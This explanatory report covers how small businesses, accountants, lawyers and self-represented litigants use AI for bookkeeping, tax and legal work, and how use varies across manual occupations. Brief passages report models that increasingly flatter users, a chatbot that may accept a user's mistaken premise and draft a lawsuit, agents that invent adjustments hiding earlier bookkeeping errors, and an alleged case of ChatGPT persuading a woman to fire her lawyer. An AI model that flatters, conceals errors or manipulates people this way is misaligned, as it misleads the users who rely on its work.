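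The bookkeeper then assigns the transaction to an account, which is a category such as rent or office supplies in the firm's list (its chart of accounts). Older software follows fixed rules, such as filing payments to the stationery chain Staples under office supplies. If it has no rule for a payee, it leaves the payment for a person. A language model can make a reasonable guess about a new payee, but payments to the same company can belong in different accounts. An Uber ride to a meeting is travel, while a ride that forms part of a service sold to a customer is a cost of sales, so only someone who knows what the ride was for can check the category.

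The next step is matching payments to invoices. Rules work well when the amount and invoice number agree exactly. A language model is more useful in untidy cases, such as when a customer pays two invoices with one transfer and writes only "March, thanks". Models still make mistakes with this kind of matching, and they repeatedly failed to link related documents in *FinBalance* (2026), a test of turning business documents into accounts. A person should check part payments and disputed bills.

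At the end of the month, the bookkeeper reconciles the books by checking them against the bank statement. *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026), a test by DualEntry, which sells accounting software, includes an example in which the bank shows $8,200 and the books show $9,700. A $1,500 deposit that the bank has not yet processed explains the whole difference. Ordinary software does the subtraction, and a language model can suggest the reason for the gap. The bookkeeper also makes adjustments, such as recording $1,000 of a $12,000 annual insurance premium as a January expense.

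Reconciliation catches missing and duplicated payments, but not payments in the wrong category. The bank balance is the same whether a $60 lunch is recorded as travel or advertising, so someone has to look for those errors separately.

Tax software prepares the return by applying official rules to the year's totals. A language model can explain a question on the form, gather documents or suggest which costs are deductible. It is less reliable at long calculations, but it can pass them to a calculator or a tax program. The owner or an accountant then reviews and signs the return.

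### Chatbots and accounting programs

An owner can do some of this by pasting transactions into ChatGPT. The chatbot has only what the owner pasted, which may not include the firm's list of accounts or how the firm recorded transactions with the same supplier last month. Someone also has to enter the answers in the books.

A language model inside an accounting program can draw on the firm's past entries, and the program can save the model's work as a draft for a person to approve. The program can also limit the model to accounts on the firm's list. Public Accountant reports that this limit reduced miscoded transactions in a test by Digits, which sells AI accounting software.

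Agents make the distinction less clear, because they can open files and operate other programs. *Claude is my accountant now* (Moriarity, 2026) describes trying Claude on the books of a business with about $20,000 of revenue in 2025. Moriarity's father is an accountant, and he and most of his colleagues used language models mainly for simpler jobs such as research and writing documents.

Business owners don't always count using AI for accounting as AI use. Ramp quotes a Census Bureau document on interviews with businesses, some of which answered no to the question about AI but turned out to use it for work such as accounting.

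### How many people use AI for accounts

Few American firms seem to use AI for finance and accounting. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* lists IT as the third most common business function for AI in the Census supplement. Finance and accounting ranked lower, so at most about 7% of all firms used AI for that work.

The true figure is probably nearer 5%. LendingTree, apparently using the same supplement, reports that 36.5% of businesses planning to use AI within six months intended to use it for finance and accounting. For the three most common functions, current use was about 83% of planned use on average. If the same is true of finance, about 30% of the 18% of firms with AI in a business function used it there:

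0.83 × 36.5 ≈ 30%

0.30 × 18 ≈ 5% of all firms

Ireland's Central Statistics Office found a similar rate, with 4.7% of enterprises using AI for accounting or financial management in 2025.

Surveys by accounting firms give much higher figures. In late 2024, 71% of 2,900 companies worldwide told KPMG that they used AI in corporate finance, and 41% used it to at least a moderate degree, according to the research institute Brookings. Among the 300 American companies, the shares were 88% and 62%. KPMG sells advice on AI, and companies with a corporate finance department are mostly much larger than the firms that make up most of the Census count. A 2025 poll by Deloitte, which also sells such advice, found that only 13.5% of finance and accounting professionals worked at firms that already used AI agents.

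There is less evidence on individual accountants. Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 of them in November 2024 and March 2025. About 10% used AI in their daily routines and another 10% had never tried it, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*. Nearly all respondents were customers of a company that sells AI accounting software, so accountants in general probably used AI less. The survey is also more than 18 months old.

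Finance staff at large organisations also use chatbots for accounts. *How Organizations Use AI* reports that a large share of ChatGPT Enterprise users get help with financial and tax tasks, but that these tasks make up relatively few of their messages.

There is little good evidence about owners who do their own books. Few of the small businesses in the Bluehost survey used an AI tool made for accounting, but some of the many that used ChatGPT must have asked it about their books.

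### Accountants who use AI and those who don't

The best field evidence comes from the same study. Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, combined their survey with records from 79 small and medium-sized firms that used their partner company's software, covering hundreds of thousands of transactions. A blog post with long extracts from the paper, *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), gives these differences between accountants who used AI and those who did not:

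| Measure | Difference for AI users |
|---|---|
| Clients supported per week | 55% more |
| Share of working time spent on data entry (extensive users) | 8.5 percentage points less |
| Number of different accounts used in the books | 12% more |
| Time taken to close the month's books | 7.5 days less |

The drop in data entry is about 3.4 hours of a 40-hour week. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, describes it as 8.5% less time on routine work. That would be a much smaller saving, 51 minutes a week for someone who spends ten hours a week on data entry.

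The accountants took an average of 21.6 days to close a month. AI users finished 7.5 days sooner than non-users, which the blog calls a 35% reduction because it divides 7.5 by that average. But if the average includes AI users, non-users must take longer than 21.6 days. With equal numbers of each, non-users would take about 25 days and users about 18, a reduction of about 30%.

Using more accounts makes a firm's books more detailed. For example, it might record bonuses, benefits and meals separately instead of putting everything under payroll. This makes the reports more useful if the entries are correct, but a detailed entry can still be wrong.

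These comparisons don't show that AI caused the whole difference, because the firms chose whether to use it. An accountant who frees up 8.5% of the week can't serve 55% more clients with those hours alone. Either AI also sped up other work, or the accountants who adopted it already had more clients or clients with simpler books.

Choi and Xie acknowledge this problem in their registration of a randomised experiment, for which they planned to recruit about 300 accountants. In a pilot, participants with AI help sorted transactions faster and more accurately than those without. This is better evidence that AI helps with sorting, but it doesn't show how AI affects closing times or client numbers.

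Experienced accountants used AI more than junior ones did for sorting transactions and less for accruals, which are adjustments for income or costs that belong to the month but haven't yet been paid. They were also more likely to step in when the software reported low confidence. Murray reports that junior staff tended to accept its suggestions even when it had marked them as uncertain. That weakens the usual safeguard, in which a person corrects the items the software flags as doubtful.

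In the survey, 62% of accountants worried about errors, 43% about data security and 37% about job stability. In a later study for Scotland's institute of chartered accountants, 72% feared generative AI could make errors or wrong decisions, according to Scottish Financial Review's *Gen AI will make mistakes, say 72% of accountants* (2026).

### Can a model keep a firm's books?

In 2025 the startup Penrose tested whether language models could keep the books of a real software company, with millions of dollars in revenue, for a year. Public Accountant reports that after the first month of the test, called AccountingBench, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's. By the end they were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. The models sometimes recorded transactions before working out what the source data meant, and then failed to correct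 the mistakes.

Models have improved since then, but they still struggle with complicated month-end work. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in July on 160 tasks at ten fictional companies. The data company Mercor built the test with Ramp, which sells accounting software. In a typical task, a model must find and read seven or eight files, and graders check its answer against about 14 criteria that accountants wrote.

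The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria. Each model tried every task eight times, and none got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right on all eight tries. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reports that 58% of the tasks were never fully solved by any model. About seven in ten failures by the top three models were reasoning errors, such as finding a discrepancy early on and then leaving it out of the final entry.

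Scores are much higher on short tasks. In DualEntry's October 2026 test of 101 tasks, which has since added newer models, the two best models each passed 91.1%. One of them, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 86.1% of the tasks on all three attempts. The best score in an earlier round was 77.3%, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*, but the test has changed, so the two results are only roughly comparable. The pass mark is lenient, since an answer can pass with 0.8 out of 1.

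Transactions are harder to sort when their descriptions reveal less. Three models got all 13 of DualEntry's sorting tasks right, but one of those tasks was an easy one, a $450 payment to Staples. Real bank lines are less obvious. Hapke, Pu and colleagues (2026), who work for Digits, tested 19 general models on 17,792 transactions from more than 100 small businesses, and none sorted more than 73% correctly. Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* reports a later test on 2,000 transactions, in which the best general model reached 81%, or 87% with extra tools and instructions, and the company's own system reached 97.8%.

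Digits has an obvious interest in that last result. More surprisingly, five general models beat the outsourced accountants in the test, so the accountants must have scored below 81%. They may not have known the businesses well, and a bookkeeper who has worked for the same shop for years would probably do better.

None of these newer tests makes a model keep the same company's books for a year, which is what made AccountingBench so hard. DualEntry restores its test company to the same clean state for every model, and each APEX company is frozen at the end of one month. A model that does well on them could still go wrong over a full year.

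### What a 2% error rate means

Suppose a firm has 300 transactions a month and its software sorts 98% of them correctly, about what Digits reports for its own system. Six transactions a month are then wrong on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of a month without any is:

0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0023

That is about one month in 400. With the best general model in Digits' test, at 81%, there would be 57 errors a month.

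Suppose the software flags 30 of the 300 transactions as doubtful, and these include four fifths of the six errors. A person who checks those 30 instead of all 300, and corrects them properly, removes about five errors (0.8 × 6 = 4.8) and leaves about one. But if the reviewer accepts the software's wrong suggestion for half of the flagged errors, as a junior accountant might, between three and four errors remain.

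Errors aren't really independent, because firms pay the same suppliers every month. If the software misreads a supplier's invoice once, it is likely to do so again. There will therefore be more months without errors than one in 400.

Even with a low error rate, software can leave the books badly wrong if it repeats the same error. For example, a firm might pay $1,000 a month on a loan, of which $800 repays the debt and $200 is interest. Only the interest is an expense, but the software records the whole payment as an expense. If that is the only error in 300 lines each month, the software is 99.7% accurate, but after a year the books understate profit and overstate debt by $9,600 each.

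An early mistake can also carry over into later work. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026), a study of how AI agents fail at long tasks, describes agents that treat an early error as correct and reuse it, so the final result is consistent but wrong. In bookkeeping, a wrong closing balance in January becomes the opening balance for February. The model may then invent an adjustment to make February agree with the bank, which hides the original error and adds another.

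### Tax questions

On 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, the share of Claude conversations about tax was eight times as high as on an average day in May, according to Anthropic. It was about as high on the 15th and dropped sharply on the 16th. May is a quiet month for tax, so the increase over February or March would be smaller. The timing suggests that many people were finishing their own returns and had little time left to check an answer.

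Anthropic's data don't show whether the answers were right, and there is little direct evidence on how well chatbots answer ordinary taxpayers' questions. Benchek and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, averaged 85.1% on four professional exams after the researchers gave it ten example questions. One of the exams was for enrolled agents, who are licensed to represent taxpayers before the US tax authority.

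Current models are much better than GPT-4, but exam questions include all the facts needed to answer them. A freelancer who asks whether she can deduct her spare room as an office may not mention that guests also sleep there, which usually rules out the deduction in the United States. A chatbot that doesn't ask could describe the law correctly and still give her the wrong answer.

The taxpayer generally bears the cost of a mistake. In the United States, whoever signs a return is responsible for its contents, even if an accountant or a program prepared it. If the owner in the loan example pays tax at 25%, the extra $9,600 of expenses cuts the tax bill by $2,400. The owner would have to pay that back with interest. A penalty for negligence, normally 20% of the unpaid tax, would add $480.

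Taxpayers can sometimes avoid the penalty by showing that they gave a qualified adviser all the facts and relied on the advice in good faith. A chatbot's answer probably would not count as such advice. Terms of use for AI bookkeeping software can also make customers responsible for checking its output before they approve it.

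## How are they used for legal research and documents?

Surveys by companies that sell software to lawyers find that about seven in ten lawyers in small American practices use AI for their work. There are no comparable figures for small businesses without a lawyer or for people handling their own cases. But court records show that more people are suing without a lawyer, and that a growing share of complaints contain text that a language model probably wrote.

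### Lawyers in small practices

8am, which sells software to law firms, found that 69% of legal professionals in practices with one to five lawyers use AI for work, the same share as in the profession overall. Its survey of more than 1,300 people in September and October 2025 also found that use had more than doubled in a year, according to LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026). Clio, another software seller, reports similar figures in *Small Law Firms Lag Larger Peers on Using AI to Grow Revenue*, with 71% of solo lawyers and 75% of small firms using AI for legal work.

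These surveys probably overrepresent lawyers who like software. Goldschlag's figures from the Census survey imply that only about a third of firms in professional services, the sector that includes law, used AI in November 2025. But the Census survey can miss lawyers' use of personal accounts, so the true share of small practices using AI is probably between that figure and those from the other surveys.

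In a survey reported in Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), 70% of lawyers at firms of all sizes used AI at least once a week. The share using it three or more times a week rose from 27% in 2025 to 47% in 2026. The most common uses were legal research, correspondence, and writing and summarising documents.

Most small practices that use AI rely on general chatbots such as ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Small Law AI Use Isn't Translating Into Revenue, Report Says*. Price is one likely reason. Above the Law's *Lessons From the ABA's Second Report* (2025), which discusses an American Bar Association report, describes many of the most advanced legal tools as too expensive for smaller firms.

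Clio found that fewer than a third of solo and small firms had increased their revenue with AI, although many reported faster and better work. This may be because many lawyers charge by the hour. A lawyer who drafts a contract in one hour instead of three bills two fewer hours, unless they spend that time on work for another client.

### How the tools answer a legal question

Most public chatbots don't search a legal database when someone asks for cases, according to the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine (2026). A general chatbot can answer a legal question from its training alone. Court citations are easy to imitate because they all have the same form: two names, a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page number and a year. A model can fill in each part convincingly even if the case doesn't exist, an error known as a hallucination.

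A legal research tool first searches a collection of statutes and court decisions for passages that match the question. It then gives the best matches to a language model, which writes an answer with links to them. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes invented cases much less likely because the model has real ones to work from.

It can still go wrong at either stage. If a tenant in Ohio asks about a deposit, the search may return a decision from Indiana, or one that a higher court has since overturned. The model may then mistake the losing side's argument for the court's ruling, or add a sentence from its training that none of the passages supports. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should test both whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim for the relevant place, date and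 court.

An early study by Dahl and colleagues (2024), cited in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), found that general models hallucinated answers to between 58% (GPT-4) and 88% (Llama 2) of questions about federal court cases.

In 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford ran the best-known test of legal research tools, putting more than 200 questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two largest legal publishers. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that didn't support it. The tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). That count includes answers that misdescribed real cases, so the tools invented cases less often than that.

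Models have improved a lot since then. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI gave ChatGPT and human lawyers the same legal research questions. ChatGPT scored 80% and the lawyers 71%, according to *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America*, a blog post by the law firm DK Law. A Stanford study from November 2026, which was not specific to law, found that the newest models hardly ever invent references but have become more inclined to flatter users, according to *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report by Губайловский.

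The remaining errors are harder to spot. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes how Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, tested briefs written by AI. In those tests, even the strongest models sometimes made needless concessions, left out good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Hicks works for the Free Law Project, a non-profit whose free lookup tool shows whether a case exists. Someone still has to read the case to check whether it supports the argument, and only a person who knows the dispute is likely to notice a needless concession.

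### Small firms without a lawyer

Surveys of small firms don't seem to have separate questions about using AI for legal work. The closest figure is from the Census Bureau's AI supplement, in which about 11% of all firms had workers who analysed documents with AI. That would include an owner who asked ChatGPT to explain a lease, but also one who asked it to summarise a supplier's catalogue, so the share of firms that use AI to read contracts is probably well below 11%.

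Explaining a contract is one of the safer legal uses, because the owner can paste in the whole text and the model can work from that instead of relying on its recall of cases. A chatbot can point out that a lease renews automatically unless the tenant gives 90 days' notice, and the owner can check that clause in a minute. The greater risk is that the chatbot misses a rule that isn't in the contract, such as a local law that makes one of its clauses invalid. Chatbots missed the food licence in this way in DevelopmentAid's test.

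An owner can also have a chatbot draft a job offer, a website's terms of sale or a letter demanding payment from a customer. If the customer still refuses to pay, the company will usually need a lawyer to sue outside small claims court, because US federal courts and most state courts don't let a company represent itself the way an individual can.

### People handling their own cases

Many more people now sue in US federal courts without a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that cases involving self-represented people, excluding prisoners' cases, made up about 11% of federal civil cases for two decades but 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The growth was in areas that mainly require a clear account of what happened, such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure. Patent and securities fraud cases, which need sustained expertise, showed essentially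 no growth.

Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on a random sample of 1,600 federal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. The share containing AI-written text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. The detector flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before ChatGPT, so false alarms can't explain the rise.

These trends don't prove that AI caused the increase in lawsuits, and data from Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, suggest that it may not have caused all of it. Self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT's release and 6,423 after it, so the additional cases make up about a third of the new total:

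(6,423 − 4,152) ÷ 6,423 ≈ 35%

If AI caused all the additional cases, and those plaintiffs filed what it wrote, about 35% of complaints should look AI-written. Cohen-Sasson's measure of writing style flagged 13.9% of complaints, after subtracting the share it would have flagged before ChatGPT. That figure covers only complaints written without a court form, in the two categories where self-representation grew most, so the comparison is rough. The measure also misses people who took a chatbot's advice but wrote the complaint themselves. Either there are many such people or something else also led more people to sue.

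AI doesn't seem to help these plaintiffs win. Cohen-Sasson found that courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others, and that people who filed flagged complaints were no more likely to win. The flagged complaints cited more law and more often came from people who appeared in the data for the first time.

The higher dismissal rate doesn't show that AI made anyone's case worse. A chatbot may encourage people with weak claims to sue when they would previously have given up, perhaps after several lawyers turned them down. Timing could also raise the dismissal rate. AI use has grown quickly, so flagged complaints are probably newer on average, and the new cases that have already ended probably include many early dismissals.

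Questions from people without legal training are also harder to answer than those in most tests. People leave out facts that matter, use everyday words that mean something else in law, and sometimes start from a mistaken assumption. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* warns that a model may accept the mistake and build its answer on it. For example, a worker might ask how to sue for "wrongful termination" because her boss gave no reason for firing her. In most US states an employer doesn't need a reason, so a chatbot should first ask whether she had complained about safety or discrimination, but one that tends to agree with its users may draft the lawsuit without asking.

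### Invented citations

In 2023 a federal judge in New York penalised two lawyers for filing a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has collected decisions about such filings in a public database since 2025. The database contained 2,334 cases from around the world in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

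Most of the cases are American, and most of those involve people without a lawyer. Vaquill AI (2026), which sells legal data, counted the US entries on 12 October:

| US entries in Charlotin's database | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 885 | 59% |
| Lawyers | 587 | 39% |
| All US entries | 1,492 | 100% |

Entries involving US lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Courts usually don't establish which tool a lawyer used. When they do, it is most often ChatGPT, but products made for lawyers appear in at least 30 entries.

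The total may now be growing more slowly. Robert reports 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes this mostly to better AI. That is plausible, but the latest figures will probably rise. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 recorded for the fourth quarter, so Charlotin must still have been adding cases from earlier quarters.

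Other countries have smaller counts. National Magazine reports that Canadian courts and tribunals flagged 249 fictitious citations in 138 decisions between January 2024 and mid-April 2026. A British barrister's list of suspected and confirmed cases reached 100 in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

These counts can't give an error rate, which would be the number of filings with invented citations divided by the number of all filings written with AI, because nobody knows either number. Charlotin's database includes only cases in which a court or tribunal discussed the problem, so it omits fake citations that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored.

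The number of briefs with invented cases can also rise while AI tools become more reliable. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 briefs written with AI in one year, and 10% contain an invented case. The next year they file 5,000, and 3% do. The number with an invented case rises from 100 to 150, even though the error rate falls by more than two thirds.

For the same reason, the 59% doesn't show that people without lawyers make this mistake more often than lawyers do. Law360's finding that most of the lawyers who got into trouble in 2025 were from small firms doesn't show that small-firm lawyers make it more often either, since most American law firms are small. Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. American federal district courts alone receive about 300,000 new civil lawsuits a year, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

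### Are the chats confidential?

In US law, attorney-client privilege normally lets a client keep private conversations with a lawyer out of court. A separate rule protects work product, meaning notes and other material prepared for a lawsuit. In 2026, American courts began to decide whether either rule covers conversations with a chatbot.

The best-known ruling is Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. His lawyers hadn't asked him to do this. FBI agents found about 31 of the documents when they searched his home. Judge Rakoff decided that prosecutors could read them because Claude isn't a lawyer, its privacy policy allowed Anthropic to disclose chats to others, and Heppner had acted on his own. Anything his lawyers had told him also lost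 its protection once he typed it into Claude. Rakoff added that he might have ruled differently if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude.

People without lawyers have done better. The table combines rulings from Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) and Gregg and Clinton's *AI Discovery After Heppner* (2026).

| Case | Date in 2026 | Who used the AI | Result |
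|---|---|---|---|
| Warner v. Gilbarco | 10 February | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Protected as work product |
| United States v. Heppner | 17 February | Criminal defendant with lawyers | Not protected |
| Morgan v. V2X | 30 March | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Work product can be protected, but not the name of the tool |
| Assini v. Hayward | 4 June | Defendant without a lawyer | Court blocked a demand to OpenAI for the prompts |
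| Fontainebleau v. Boteach | 21 October | Defendant | No automatic protection; the defendant must justify it for each document |

The results differ partly because attorney-client privilege is easier to lose than work-product protection. A client usually loses the privilege by telling any outsider. Work product loses its protection only if it goes to the opponent or somewhere the opponent is likely to get it, and the court in Warner considered ChatGPT a tool rather than a person. The judges also disagree about whose work product counts. Rakoff required a lawyer's involvement, while the court in Morgan reasoned that a person without a lawyer is both the party and the advocate.

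Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call Rakoff's ruling flawed and argue that it would take privilege away from a defendant who used an AI translator. That seems to follow from his reasoning about confidentiality, and it would be harsh on someone who shares no language with their lawyer.

Small firms without a lawyer may have the least protection. Work-product protection covers only material prepared because of a lawsuit that someone has filed or expects. If an owner asks ChatGPT in March whether she can dismiss a pregnant employee and faces a lawsuit in September, she may have to hand over the chat. A business subscription doesn't necessarily solve this. Bloomberg Law's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) warns that the ruling's reasoning extends to some business services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions,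 and suggests having a lawyer oversee their use.

People who use AI on the other side's documents also risk breaking a court order. In December 2026 a Kansas judge ruled that Alan Tillman, who was defending himself against Airbnb, had broken an order protecting the company's confidential files by giving an AI agent access to a folder containing them (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). Tillman argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive, but the judge held that giving the agent access was enough.

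### Who is responsible for bad advice?

A lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it, no matter which tool wrote it. In April 2026, in a case involving a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product made for legal work, a federal appeals court warned that such tools can still make errors. Penalties are usually modest. Vaquill AI found a median penalty of $3,000 among the US lawyer entries that list an amount, though the largest was about $110,000.

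People who take bad legal advice from a chatbot are still responsible for what they file, and they have no lawyer to sue for malpractice. By March 2026 at least 24 Americans without lawyers had received fines or other monetary penalties in cases involving AI, including one who had to pay more than $66,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. Charlotin told Bloomberg Law that many of these people also file abusive lawsuits, so invented citations were often only one reason for the penalty.

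It is less clear whether the AI company shares any responsibility. US states generally allow only licensed lawyers to give advice on a person's particular legal problem, and a chatbot may do something very similar when a user describes a dispute. In March 2026 an insurer sued OpenAI for practising law without a licence, alleging that ChatGPT had convinced a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability claim she had already settled. If courts accept that argument, AI companies may stop their chatbots from answering many legal questions.

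### Does AI give more people access to justice?

David Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, says in Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (2026) that licensing protects people from bad legal services but can also keep help out of reach and lawyers' earnings high. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, the alternative to a chatbot is often no help at all. A chatbot that is right four times out of five may be much better than that, particularly if the person only needs to understand a letter from a landlord or find out when a reply is due.

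But poor filings take up other people's time and money. Shah and Levy found that by mid-2025, the number of documents and other entries from the first 180 days of self-represented cases was 158% above its pre-AI average. These cases weren't ending sooner, and Congress has added few judges. Opponents also have to pay their own lawyers to answer each filing. However, some of the extra activity may be worthwhile if people are now replying to motions they would once have missed.

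The people who benefit may not be those in greatest need, since Cohen-Sasson reports that growth in federal lawsuits doesn't closely follow which groups have the least money. There is also no clear sign that people are replacing lawyers with chatbots. Filings by plaintiffs with lawyers fell by only 3%, and in one of the two categories Cohen-Sasson studied most closely, the decline began before ChatGPT was released.

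Federal lawsuits are also a poor place to look for the main benefit. State and local courts handle more than 90% of American civil cases, and Engstrom points out that people without lawyers are often defendants facing a bank or another institution. A tenant or debtor who replies competently and on time may avoid losing by default, even if the reply cites no cases. Neither study of federal complaints can measure that kind of success.

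## How far does use reach trades and jobs with little computer work?

Few people in most hands-on jobs use generative AI for their work. In the Real-Time Population Survey's four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, 10.4% of painters, 11.2% of general maintenance workers and 13.8% of janitors and building cleaners used it for work, compared with about 80% of computer programmers and chief executives. But Equitable Growth also reports high rates in a few manual jobs and a very low rate among receptionists, who mostly handle information.

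| Occupation | Workers who use generative AI for their job |
|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 81.2% |
| Chief executives | 79.7% |
| Industrial electrical and electronics repairers | 73.2% |
| Construction equipment operators | 60.7% |
| Shuttle drivers and chauffeurs | 55.9% |
| Laundry and dry-cleaning workers | 49.0% |
| Food preparation and serving supervisors | 26.2% |
| Stockers and order fillers | 14.8% |
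| Janitors and building cleaners | 13.8% |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 11.3% |
| Fast food and counter workers | 11.3% |
| General maintenance and repair workers | 11.2% |
| Painters and paperhangers | 10.4% |
| Licensed practical and vocational nurses | 10.4% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% |
| Animal caretakers | 5.3% |

Many of these figures come from small samples. If painters are about 0.3% of American workers, only around 40 of the survey's nearly 14,000 respondents were painters. The margin of error for their rate is then about 9 percentage points, so the true share could easily be 5% or 18%. Chance may also partly explain the unusually high rates for repairers, equipment operators and drivers.

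The survey's respondents come from an online panel and are paid to take part. A painter who answers online surveys for money is probably more comfortable with computers than one who doesn't, so the true rates in manual jobs may be even lower. However, the survey's estimate of ChatGPT use in the whole population is close to the estimate from another survey, which sampled home addresses and included people without internet access.

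The survey may also miss some use for work. An electrician who asks ChatGPT at home about a fault she couldn't find that afternoon might count this as use outside her job.

### Is manual work the reason?

The rates are probably low because a chatbot can't do physical work such as painting walls or mopping floors. No respondent regularly used AI for driving trucks, collecting specimens from patients or preparing treatment rooms, among other tasks.

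This can't be the whole explanation, because receptionists use AI less than painters and cleaners do. Receptionists are a common occupation, so around 100 of them probably took part. That would give a margin of error of about 5 points, which is too small for chance to explain why their rate is so far below the average for all workers.

The rates for individual tasks don't divide neatly into manual work and paperwork either. Nobody regularly used AI to record service or repair activities, or to arrange deliveries. But 34.1% of people who position tools or equipment used AI for that, as did 37.9% of those who test sites or materials for environmental hazards. Both rates are about four times what exposure scores predict. People presumably use AI for the thinking these tasks involve, such as working out how to set up a machine or what a test result means.

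The 0% for service records is surprising, because a language model can easily turn "replaced pump, tested OK" into a tidy report. But many repair firms already have a form or an app for this, and typing four words into it is quicker than asking a chatbot for a paragraph that nobody needs. The result could partly be chance as well, since the researchers include tasks with as few as 20 respondents. If one in ten mechanics used AI for their records, the chance of finding no users among 20 would be:

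0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

Workers' own accounts also suggest that the main divide isn't between desk and manual work. According to Carrier Management (2026), 45% of AI users in service jobs told Gallup that AI had made them at least somewhat more productive, compared with about six in ten in managerial, healthcare and technology roles. Kemp reports in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* that users in service and office support jobs were more likely than others to see little or no benefit, or a negative effect. Office support workers therefore seem closer to service workers than to managers in how much they benefit, even though they work at computers all day.

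### Rates by sector

*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) gives quarterly results from the same survey for broader groups. Single quarters are unreliable. The rate for personal care and service workers, who include hairdressers and childcare workers, went from 17.7% to 43.3% and then to 14.6% within six months. Their work can't have changed that much, so the table averages the results over a year.

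| Group | Average, Q3 2024–Q2 2025 | Average, Q3 2025–Q2 2026 | Latest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 33.0% | 41.7% | 45.2% |
| Construction industry, including office staff | 35.0% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Construction and extraction occupations | 33.5% | 33.4% | 33.9% |
| Production occupations, such as machinists | 28.4% | 35.9% | 37.9% |
| Accommodation and food services | 17.6% | 24.4% | 30.5% |
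| Personal care and service occupations | 22.5% | 24.9% | 20.8% |
| Community and social service occupations | 32.3% | 41.0% | 50.1% |

The latest quarter is the second of 2026, except for community and social service workers, whose results end in the first.

The rate for construction and extraction occupations is about three times the rate for painters because the group includes site supervisors and building inspectors, who write reports and schedules, as well as roofers and labourers.

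The lack of growth among construction workers is partly due to an unusually high first figure. Their rate was 43.4% in August 2024 and fell to 27.3% three months later. The higher figure is hard to reconcile with the survey's first published results, in which only one in five workers in construction, installation, repair and transport used generative AI on the job, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. Without that quarter, the group's first-year average is 30.2%, and its rate then rose by about 3 points, compared with almost 9 points for all workers.

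Evidence on transport is patchy. Rates by occupation range from 14.8% for people who stock shelves and fill orders to 55.9% for shuttle drivers and chauffeurs. The researchers mention that AI can help with directions, which would suit a chauffeur planning a day of pickups.

There is even less evidence on farming. The Census Bureau's business survey leaves out farms, and the Real-Time Population Survey has so few farm workers that its researchers combine them with construction workers when they weight the results. Farm labourers are well under 1% of American workers, so each round of that survey probably includes only about 20 or 25. Farmers who run their own farms aren't in that group, because the official occupational classification counts them as managers.

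Firms in hands-on sectors also report low use. The U.S. Census Bureau found that around 14% of retail businesses used AI in early May 2026, compared with 19.8% of all businesses, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and 39.7% in the information sector. JPMorganChase found that fewer than 10% of its small-business customers in construction had paid for AI by the end of 2025.

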